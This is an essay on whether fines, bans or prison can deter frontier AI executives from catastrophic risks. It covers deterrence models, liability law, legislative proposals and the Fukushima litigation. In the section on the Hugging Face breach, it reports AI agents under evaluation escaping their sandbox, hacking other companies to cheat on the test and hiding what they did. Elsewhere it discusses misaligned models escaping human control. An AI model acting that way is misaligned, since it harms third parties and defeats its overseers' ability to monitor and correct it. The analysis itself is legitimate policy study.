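# Limits of personal deterrence against catastrophic and irreversible AI harms

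## What does it take to deter an executive?

Personal deterrence is the attempt to prevent a harmful act by threatening the individual who decides on it, and not only their organisation. In AI, this means proposals to fine the heads of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), ban them from the industry or imprison them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AI that surpasses people, makes the common argument that executives should be personally liable as well as their companies, because lawsuits take years and the eventual fines are inconsequential to such companies.

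Such a threat has to change decisions like the following. A chief executive has a new model almost ready for release. One legally required safety check remains, a test of whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and it will take a month. She can wait for the result, or skip the check and release the model a month earlier, ahead of a rival. The case and the numbers attached to it below are invented, but it is realistic that skipping the check will usually do no harm, because the model would have passed. That causes much of the difficulty of deterring her.

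### The comparison

The usual way to analyse an executive's choice goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats lawbreaking as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the utility she expects from it exceeds what she could get by using her time and resources in another way. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, and need not have unusual motives.

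Let g be the executive's gain from releasing early, f the penalty and p the probability that she will suffer it. If she cares only about average outcomes (economists call her risk neutral), the threat deters her when p × f is larger than g. Suppose releasing a month early is worth $20 million to her, the fine is $100 million and the probability is 10 percent. The expected penalty is only $10 million, so she releases early. The state could deter her by raising the probability above 20 percent or the fine above $200 million.

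In that rule, p is the probability that the act leads to the penalty. Somebody must notice the act, a prosecutor must bring a case and a court must convict. If the law punishes her only when the model causes a disaster, the disaster must happen too. If skipping the check leads to disaster one time in a hundred, and prosecutors then win a conviction half the time, p is half of one percent and the $100 million fine counts as $500,000 in her calculation.

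A penalty like this, which a court imposes because harm has happened, is an ex post sanction. An ex ante duty is a legal obligation that the state can enforce before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does. A duty to run the check is an ex ante duty, because a regulator could punish her for skipping it even if the model turned out to be harmless. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, illustrate the difference with a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can punish the bad storage, or wait for the tank to rupture and punish the spill.

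In principle, penalizing a risky act can deter as well as penalizing the harm it causes. But the penalty for the act can be far smaller, because expected harm is smaller than actual harm, and that matters when people have limited assets. If a disaster would cost $1 billion and skipping a safety check adds a one percent chance of it, the expected harm is $10 million. A fine of $10 million that always follows the skipped check deters a risk-neutral executive as much as a fine of $1 billion that always follows the disaster. Polinsky and Shavell also give a drawback of penalizing the act, which is that someone has to estimate its expected harm, whereas after a disaster a court need only measure the damage. For a new AI model, nobody knows how much skipping a check adds to the chance of disaster, which this example assumes is one percent.

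Courts also make mistakes, and both kinds weaken the threat. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for skipping a check, and wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for executives who ran it. The deterrent is the difference between these two penalties. Suppose investigators examine half of all releases, the fine is $100 million, and courts wrongly acquit 30 percent of the executives who skipped the check and wrongly convict 10 percent of those who ran it. Skipping the check then costs $35 million in expectation and running it costs $5 million, so the deterrent is $30 million, compared with $50 million if courts made no mistakes.

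Writers on punishment distinguish a threat's certainty (the probability that the penalty will follow the act), its severity (how much the penalty hurts the person who bears it), and its delay (the time between act and penalty). For a risk-neutral person, a given percentage increase in certainty deters exactly as much as the same percentage increase in severity. Becker showed that certainty matters more for people who like risk, and severity for people who dislike it. It seems at least possible that people who found and run AI companies like risk.

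The tenth year in prison may not hurt as much as the first. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, work through a case in which the first year causes a person 200 units of suffering, through humiliation and lost reputation, and each later year causes 10. A ten-year sentence with a 50 percent chance of conviction then carries 145 units of expected suffering. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth raises this to 155, while raising the chance of conviction by a fifth raises it to 174. An executive whose standing collapses when she enters prison looks much like this case, so doubling the maximum sentence may do little more to deter her.

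Delay weakens a penalty through discounting, the habit of giving less weight to later events. The same authors calculate that at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only 62 percent heavier. They apply this to the years a person serves, but the calculation also works for the wait before a verdict. At the same rate, a $100 million fine that arrives eight years after the release is equivalent to about $47 million on the day of the decision, and a 10 percent chance of that fine is equivalent to less than $5 million. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, had already argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that an immediate punishment is more useful.

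The executive responds to all of this as she perceives it, and her beliefs about the probability of conviction may be far from the truth. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviews research on ordinary crime, which suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. That finding may not apply to executives, and the evidence from dangerous industries needs separate treatment.

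### Who bears the penalty, and in what form

When a court fines the company, the fine affects the executive only through her shares and her job. If she owns 2 percent of the company, a $1 billion fine costs her about $20 million, which in the example only cancels her gain. The rest comes from other shareholders, and Polinsky and Shavell remark in their 2008 survey that people are unlikely to consider shareholders and customers responsible. The state also can't threaten a company with anything much worse than losing money. A corporation has no body to incarcerate, as Open Casebook's *Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations* explains.

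If the state fines the executive herself, she and the company can undo the fine by contract. The company may promise to pay it for her (indemnification) or pay her more in advance for running the risk. Where the law allows this, it makes no difference which of the two the state fines, unless she alone is liable for a sum she cannot pay. She and the company together then escape part of the penalty, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should fine the company for at least that part. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains that judgment-proof people, meaning those who cannot pay the full sum for which they are legally liable, have too little reason to reduce risk and too much reason to engage in risky activities.

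Prison is attractive as a threat mainly because a company cannot serve the sentence for its chief executive. Becker measured the burden of imprisonment as the earnings a person forgoes plus the value she puts on her freedom and consumption, so the same sentence is a heavier punishment for someone who could earn more outside. But prisons cost the state money, so economists usually want fines to exhaust a person's wealth before imprisonment begins. Polinsky and Shavell do see a use for prison against employees whose assets are small relative to the harm they can cause, because an employer can discipline its staff only with money. Their argument assumes that the company wants to restrain the employee. A founder who controls her own board would be the one doing the restraining, so the pressure on her has to come from outside the company.

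An industry ban takes away an executive's future income, position and influence. The loss of income may do little to deter someone who is already rich. She may care much more about losing her role in building a technology she thinks will change the world, and a company cannot easily compensate her for that. Unlike a fine, a ban also prevents her from making the same decision again.

### Deterring and incapacitating

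Deterring an executive means changing her choice with a threat, while incapacitating her means removing her ability to act, whether or not she was ever afraid. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) shows how one can occur without the other.

In the model, people live for two periods and decide in each whether to commit a crime. In the worked example, an offender gains 10 from a crime and loses 20 for each period in prison. An old offender can lose only one period, so the state must catch at least half of all offenders to deter him (10 divided by 20). A young offender can lose 40 from two periods in prison and the 10 he would have gained from a second crime, a total of 50, so catching one in five is enough (10 divided by 50).

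If the state catches fewer than one in five offenders, it cannot deter anybody, but it may still be worth imprisoning the young offenders it does catch to prevent them from offending again (incapacitation). Suppose each crime does harm of 100 and gives the offender a gain of 10, and each period in prison costs the state 5 and the prisoner 20. Two periods cost 50 and prevent a second crime with a net harm of 90, so prison is worthwhile. If the harm were only 40, the net harm prevented would be 30 and prison would be a waste. The probability of capture doesn't affect this comparison. Incapacitation therefore looks most attractive where deterrence is weakest, when convictions are rare and harms are very large.

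In Shavell's model, removing an offender helps only by preventing later crimes. Banning a chief executive after her model has caused a catastrophe could therefore prevent only another one. To prevent the first, the state has to ban her for an earlier, smaller breach, such as skipping a safety check. Even then, her successor may take the same risks. Shavell mentions an older argument by the economist Isaac Ehrlich that new car thieves may replace those in prison because the demand for stolen cars remains. Similarly, a new chief executive would have the same investors and rivals. Where a company's culture is the problem, the Open Casebook text suggests shutting the organisation down or excluding it from certain activities.

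### Three kinds of catastrophe

The discussion so far has treated harm as a number, but for AI the kind of harm matters as much as its size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) among the severe risks. The experts placed primary responsibility for most risks on the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Each of the following examples could begin with someone skipping a check.

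A survivable catastrophe is a very large harm after which courts and governments still work. Criminals might use the new model to stop a country's payment systems for a fortnight, at a cost of many billions. The victims can sue, the state can prosecute, and the executive knows this when she decides. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) covers such risks, which it calls catastrophic yet still insurable. It is doubtful here whether any penalty can be large enough to deter her. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI, points out that a legal cap on compensation does not limit the harm itself.

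Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo or compensate, even if the courts survive it. Suppose the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, and someone uses a downloaded copy to cause a pandemic. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) cited the risk of deliberate pandemics as a reason to require developers who release weights to buy liability insurance. A court could imprison the executive a few years later, but it could not revive the dead or recall every copy of the weights. This category overlaps with the previous one, since governments may well outlast such a pandemic. The threat of punishment can still deter her beforehand, but it has to work the first time, because the state would learn that it needed a better penalty only after people had died.

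A terminal catastrophe is extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A misaligned model might spread beyond its developer's reach and gain enough power that people never recover control. No court would remain to punish anyone afterward, so a penalty that depends on this outcome has an expected value of zero, however harsh it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence, separates deterrence before the act from enforcement after it. When the leading developer releases a model, it does not know whether misalignment will produce a lesser disaster or an existential one, so the fear of liability for the lesser one can still discourage the act that risks both. This deterrence depends on the link between the two risks, so it would not affect an executive who thinks her model will either work or end everything.

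A personal threat can therefore deter an executive only if four conditions hold. Someone must survive to carry out the punishment. She must be able to bear the penalty, which for a fine means being able to pay it. The penalty, discounted for delay and for her doubt that it will come, must outweigh the gain. And rivalry must not already have forced her choice, as it may have if she believes she will lose the company by waiting a month.

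## What can an AI executive be punished for today?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union provide for fines against the company but no penalties for its chief executive. A prosecutor who wants to charge her personally has to use older criminal law, which usually requires proof that a human did something wrong with a guilty mind. In 2026 several writers and two members of Congress proposed changing this, partly because AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's computers.

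### Fines on the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

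A regulator can impose any of these fines before any harm occurs. Suppose the executive who wants to skip the biological-weapons test runs a company in California whose published framework promises the test. If she skips it, the company breaches SB 53. But she owns 2 percent of the company, so she bears only $20,000 of the maximum fine, and she gains $20 million from the early release. Article 101 allows larger fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, but her share would be €12 million, which is still less than her gain.

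Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, objects that such penalties are "just another line item" for the company. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement maker Nutrafol, has a stake in the industry as an investor in Anthropic and xAI. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible, while one who releases a dangerous system risks nothing personally. In September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House on risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, but it is voluntary.

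### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on the evaluation, and they tried to hide what they had done. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and around 700 had joined the attack.

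Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluation records and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure.

The official response has come mostly from state attorneys general. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and on August 24 Alabama subpoenaed the company under state consumer-protection laws. In *Lawfare*, lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena reviewed the new state AI statutes and concluded that arguably none required anyone to report the breach.

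These inquiries concern the company. At the end of August, Slabe thought that no court could hear a criminal case about the breach. Some weeks later, Les Leopold called for a first prosecution in Common Dreams. In mid-October, Tsetis wrote that nothing yet held the people at the top personally accountable.

### Why the older crimes fit badly

A person who did what the agents did would most obviously be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, and its offenses carry maximum sentences ranging from one to twenty years. But it requires that the person gained access intentionally or knowingly. An executive who ordered her agents to break into a rival's computers would be guilty, just as if she had used any other tool. OpenAI says its agents got around controls designed to isolate them. If so,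 nobody at the company intended the break-in, and the agents cannot be charged because they are not legal persons.

Prosecuting the company runs into the same difficulty. In the United States, a company is criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit. In England, the person who acted must be a senior manager. Both rules require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts treat an AI's conduct as that of the firm that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that a court would still have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful acts, which may be hard to prove, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. If courts accepted the proposal, it would help them convict the company but not its chief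 executive.

A person can be guilty of manslaughter or reckless homicide without intending harm, if she knew of a serious risk to life and ignored it. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, so these charges do not apply to it, but they might matter after a worse accident. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, discusses three cases that suggest how prosecutors might use such charges.

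- Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the design flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted the company.
- A self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.
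- Marjorie Knoller owned two large dogs that killed a neighbor in the hallway of their building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly warned her. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court, reviewing the case, held that this charge requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

The more specific the warnings an AI executive has received, the more her position resembles Knoller's. If her safety team tells her that a model gives amateurs usable help with a pathogen and she releases the model anyway, a prosecutor has a plausible case after a disaster. If she never has the model tested for this, her lawyers can argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. This is perverse, because testing produces the evidence against her. The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses the problem by letting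 prosecutors treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if she had known it. The breach also weakens the defense of surprise. OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", and any developer would find it difficult to claim that a second breach was unforeseeable.

The position is different when a user commits the crime with an AI system's help. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, whose suspect had used ChatGPT. To convict someone of aiding a crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant meant to further it, and knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to avoid moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries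 convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. A general chatbot that serves everyone alike is much closer to FedEx than to Backpage.

### The responsible corporate officer

One American doctrine allows an executive to be convicted without having known about the violation. The Supreme Court set it out in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and confirmed it in *United States v. Park* (1975), and in both cases a senior officer was convicted of violations his employees had committed. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with tens of thousands of employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, wrote to him, and found rodents again when they returned. The government had to show that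 Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. He was fined $250, although the food and drug law under which he was convicted also allows up to a year in prison for a first offense.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine can hold an executive liable only for an existing crime, such as keeping food in filthy conditions, which is a federal offense regardless of intent. The doctrine seems well suited to an AI chief executive, who has the authority to delay a release, but no federal law makes it a crime to release an AI model without testing it. The penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are civil, and the hacking statute requires intent.

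Congress could create such an offense, but Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined crimes without a fault requirement to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. A legislature that makes the executive easier to convict therefore probably has to accept a shorter sentence. This trade may be worthwhile. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the first year in prison causes far more suffering than any later year, and an executive might fear a likely sentence of six months more than an unlikely one of twenty years.

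### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 bars people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but only in civil suits. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame others for part of it.

AB 316 therefore removes a defense without creating a new liability. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not have used its agents' independence as a defense, but it could have argued that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. A plaintiff who sued the chief executive personally would still have to show what she had done wrong. The law covers only civil actions, so prosecutors cannot use it.

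### Proposals that punish harm

Lawyers distinguish a result offense, which requires proof that harm followed, from a conduct offense, which requires only proof of the forbidden act. The same distinction applies to civil liability, and sorting the 2026 proposals by it is more useful than sorting them by severity.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay however careful they had been. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that publishes a model's weights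 would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else's modified version caused them. Like AB 316, the bill would rule out the defense that the model acted on its own.

If a terrorist used the new model to kill 100 people, the company in the example would owe damages whether or not it had run the test, so its only incentive to test is the chance that testing prevents the disaster. Liability falls only on the developer, so the executive would lose money through her shares. Based on what has been reported, the Hugging Face breach would fall well below the threshold, and the company would owe nothing under the bill.

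Slabe proposes a crime instead, because damages move money between two parties without condemning anyone. A criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation under a supervised compliance program. He bases the offense on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, which matters because the agents in July were part of an internal test. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence.

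Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the threat of one will change how companies work. His proposal has two weaknesses as a way of deterring executives. First, it would convict only the company, although Slabe, as an adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws that carry up to 25 years in prison for officers. He argues that a corporate conviction still threatens officers' careers and reputations. Second, if legislators set a high threshold for the offence, the near misses that worry him would remain unpunished.

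Leopold wants officers to face prosecution when a system they created commits a cyberattack, and he suspects that companies would quickly install effective controls if "pacing the frontier" meant "staying out of jail". He wants prosecutors to try the hacking statute first, and legislators to amend it if it fails. The proposal would also punish results, since an officer could be prosecuted only after the system breaks in somewhere. It would be harsher than the Park doctrine if it imprisoned an officer for many years without proof that she could have prevented the attack. Leopold does not say what an officer would need to have known to be guilty.

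The economist Dean Baker, also in Common Dreams, wants the heads of AI companies to understand that they may spend much of their lives in prison if their systems cause a disaster. He prefers prosecution to regulation partly because he does not trust the current federal government to regulate, and he expects state prosecutors to act. Baker deliberately sets extinction aside. His examples are a hacked traffic-control system, falsified drug trials and a bank whose records an AI has destroyed, and courts would still function after any of these. But his main analogy is drunk driving, and police arrest drunk drivers even if they have not hit anyone. If he means the analogy literally, he is also proposing to punish company heads for testing without proper safeguards, even if no harm follows.

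### Proposals that punish conduct

Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who know that an AI system poses serious risks and release it anyway, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. None of these acts requires anyone to be harmed. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system resembles an endangerment offense, which punishes a person for creating a serious risk. Tsetis does not want to punish executives for every failure, since nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His evidence is his own experience at Nutrafol, where he says that personal liability kept him awake and made him look for dangers that were not on the safety checklist. That is believable, but he has an interest in describing himself as a careful executive, and his customers could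 at least choose whether to buy the product.

The harshest proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit the most powerful systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, then require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced models. Sanders's office cites the July breach as a reason for the bill in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

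A person who violated or tried to circumvent the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Gizmodo explains as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the prison terms would apply to certain company decisionmakers who violate the law recklessly, and that the government could seize assets connected with a violation.

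The bill punishes conduct throughout. A prosecutor would have to prove that the executive had developed or released a prohibited system, but not that it had hurt anyone. The model's good behavior would not be a defense. Because recklessness is enough, the prosecutor would not need to prove that the executive intended to break the law.

An executive would need to know which systems the ban covers, and the sponsors have already changed the definition. In the early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' statement on introducing the bill, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes systems that exceed human performance across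 most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The difference is large in practice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor might argue that such a model was already illegal under the early wording, but the company would have a much better defense under the later one. Developers also find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, so an executive might have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to risk 20 years in prison.

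She does not have to make that decision yet. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23, 2026, with support from some AI company employees, and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide wrote about it later that autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

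## Can one person pay for a catastrophe, and does prison fill the gap?

An executive can lose no more money than she has. If a frontier model stopped a country's payment systems and did $100 billion of damage, a court could order the developer's chief executive to pay all of it, but that would deter her no more than an order to pay her entire fortune. Prison is the obvious way to strengthen the deterrent, since a sentence does not depend on her wealth. Japan's courts considered both damages and prison for the former heads of the Fukushima nuclear plant's operator, but in the end imposed neither.

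### When the loss exceeds the fortune

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell considers a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause an accident and be liable for $100,000. He would treat that accident exactly like one with a liability of $30,000, because either would leave him with nothing.

In the model, x is the care a person takes, measured by what it costs him, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected loss. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by a dollar. Now suppose the person has assets y, which are less than ℓ, and must pay whenever he causes an accident (strict liability). If he is risk-neutral, he minimizes x + p(x)y. He takes too little care, because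 reducing the probability of an accident saves him only part of what it saves society. His care rises with his assets, and if they are small enough he takes none at all.

The table uses invented figures to show this for a loss of $100,000. Each of the last three columns gives the cost of care plus what the person expects to pay.

| Cost of care | Chance of accident | Can pay in full | Has $50,000 | Has $30,000 |
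|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | 5% | $7,000 | $4,500 | $3,500 |
| $4,000 | 2% | $6,000 | $5,000 | $4,600 |

Someone who can pay in full spends $4,000 on care. Someone with $50,000 spends $2,000, and someone with $30,000 spends nothing, although $4,000 of care would prevent $8,000 of expected harm.

A negligence rule does better because a person who takes as much care as the law requires owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the same care only makes liability less likely. Suppose the law requires $4,000 of care. The person with $50,000 takes full care, since his next best choice would cost him $4,500. The person with $30,000 still takes none, since risking everything he owns costs him only $3,000 on average. In this example, negligence leads anyone with more than $40,000 to take full care, while strict liability does so only for people with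 more than about $67,000.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. If a developer could not pay for the catastrophe, a negligence rule would give it a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability would. But this advantage depends on courts being able to decide how much care was enough. That is easy when a company skipped a test the law required, but very hard when nobody knows which tests would have revealed the danger.

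Negligence also does little to stop people with limited assets from taking up too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can never lose more than its $100 million. Strict liability at least puts that $100 million at risk, but under negligence a careful utility pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so the rule gives it no reason to choose a safer kind of plant. Similarly, a negligence rule might get an AI executive to run every required test without giving her any reason to ask whether the company should train the model at all.

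Suppose an executive worth $1 billion can gain $20 million by skipping a safety check that lowers the probability of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The check is worth $1 billion to the public but at most $10 million to her, or $5 million if courts would find against her only half the time. She skips it, even though the law in theory makes her liable for the whole loss.

Shavell lists several remedies. The state can require people to buy insurance or hold minimum assets before they take the risk. It can regulate safety directly, which he compared with liability in a 1984 article. It can extend liability to someone richer who controls the person taking the risk, such as an employer. And it can threaten prison, which may deter someone with too little money at stake. An AI company is nearly always richer than its chief executive, so extending liability to the company seems the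 natural solution.

### Why punish the employee if the company pays?

A company has only weak means of disciplining its employees. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show this with a numerical example in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*.

An employee can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The probability is 4 percent if she is careless and 1 percent if she takes care, which costs her $2,000 in effort. Care is well worth taking because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The company is strictly liable for the $500,000, so it wants her to be careful, but it cannot observe whether she is. The worst it can do is withhold her wages if an accident happens.

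To attract her, the job must leave her $30,000 on average after the $2,000 cost of taking care. If she takes care, she collects her wages 99 percent of the time, so the company has to offer $32,323. But at that wage, she does better by being careless. She then collects 96 percent of the time and keeps $31,030 on average. Carelessness raises her risk of losing her pay by only three percentage points, which lowers her average pay by about $970, less than the $2,000 of effort she saves.

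If the state fines her $100,000 for an accident, the company must raise her wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. She still ends up with $30,000 on average if she takes care, but only $28,000 if she doesn't, so she takes care. Any fine above $34,000 would be enough, because the fine and the lost wages together then exceed $66,667, and 3 percent of $66,667 is the $2,000 that care costs her.

The state can take more from an employee than her company can because courts often make jail the alternative to paying a criminal fine. The threat of jail gives her a reason to use up her savings and borrow from relatives. A company that wins a lawsuit against her has to find her assets, and she does not go to jail if it fails.

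The company in this example is better off when the state can fine its staff. The fine lowers its wage and liability costs from $50,000 to $38,000 per employee, because each employee causes fewer accidents. These costs fall to $37,000 if the state also reduces the company's damages by the amount of the fine, which Polinsky and Shavell recommend so that the two penalties together equal the harm.

Fines are also limited by what a person can pay. If the state could collect only $10,000 from this employee, she would become careless again. A jail term that she dreaded as much as losing a further $24,000 or more would restore her reason to take care. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend prison only when the largest fine the state can collect leaves people too careless. If everyone who causes an accident goes to prison, careful or not, the accidents prevented must also justify the burden that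 imprisonment places on society. When that burden includes the prisoner's own suffering, it may be best not to use prison at all.

The argument for prison is much stronger if only negligent employees face it. An employee who knows the standard will then meet it, so the threat works without anyone going to prison, and the drawbacks of imprisonment hardly matter. This is why the authors want strict liability for the company and a negligence standard for the individual. By this reasoning, Leopold's proposal to prosecute officers when their systems carry out cyberattacks would be harder to defend if it covered officers who had taken every reasonable precaution. The authors add that an employee who fears a wrongful conviction may become too cautious or avoid useful work.

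A 1993 paper suggested that even a corporation's president was unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps in very large companies. Some heads of AI companies are worth billions, so a fine can take much more from them, but a catastrophe could still cost far more than they own.

The other, more troubling difference is that a developer may be unable to pay for the catastrophe it causes. The company in the example wants its employee to be careful because it has to pay for the whole harm. If it could pay only $50,000, care would save it 3 percent of that, or $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 that care costs. The company would no longer want her to take care, and it would have a reason to protect her from the fine. A developer that cannot pay for the whole harm has the same incentives, so the companies where personal penalties are needed most also have the most reason to undo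 them.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The water flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received a warning in July 2002, when the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published an assessment of the ocean trench off the country's Pacific coast. The assessment put the probability of a large tsunami earthquake somewhere along that trench, including the part off Fukushima, at about 20 percent within 30 years.

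In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake would cause a 15.7-meter tsunami at the plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 meters high. According to the Tokyo High Court's later judgment, they presented this on June 10 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. The number surprised everyone who had not already seen it. The engineers said that a wall on the site would have to be about 10 meters high, though a breakwater out at sea could reduce that to about 3 meters. Muto asked for more analysis and did not say whether TEPCO would build anything. By early August the plan was for Japan's society of civil engineers to study the assessment and for TEPCO to decide on construction afterward. When the tsunami came, TEPCO had built neither the wall nor the breakwater.

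#### The award nobody could have paid

TEPCO shareholders sued the former executives on the company's behalf in March 2012. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen, which Fortune (2022) put at $97 billion. This included 1.615 trillion yen for decommissioning the plant and dealing with contaminated water, 7.0834 trillion for compensating victims, and 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and storing the waste. The court cleared a fifth defendant because it was not convinced he could have prevented the accident after he became responsible in 2010. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) reported that the award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit.

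The award was also almost entirely symbolic. If each of the four had owned a billion yen, or about $7 million, together they could have paid 0.03 percent of it. By Shavell's reasoning, an award a thousand times smaller would have frightened them just as much, because each could still have lost only a billion yen.

The liability shrank further when one defendant, former TEPCO chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024 while the appeal was pending. His wife and all but one of his children renounced their inheritance, and the remaining child accepted it on terms that limit an heir's liability for debts to the value of the estate.

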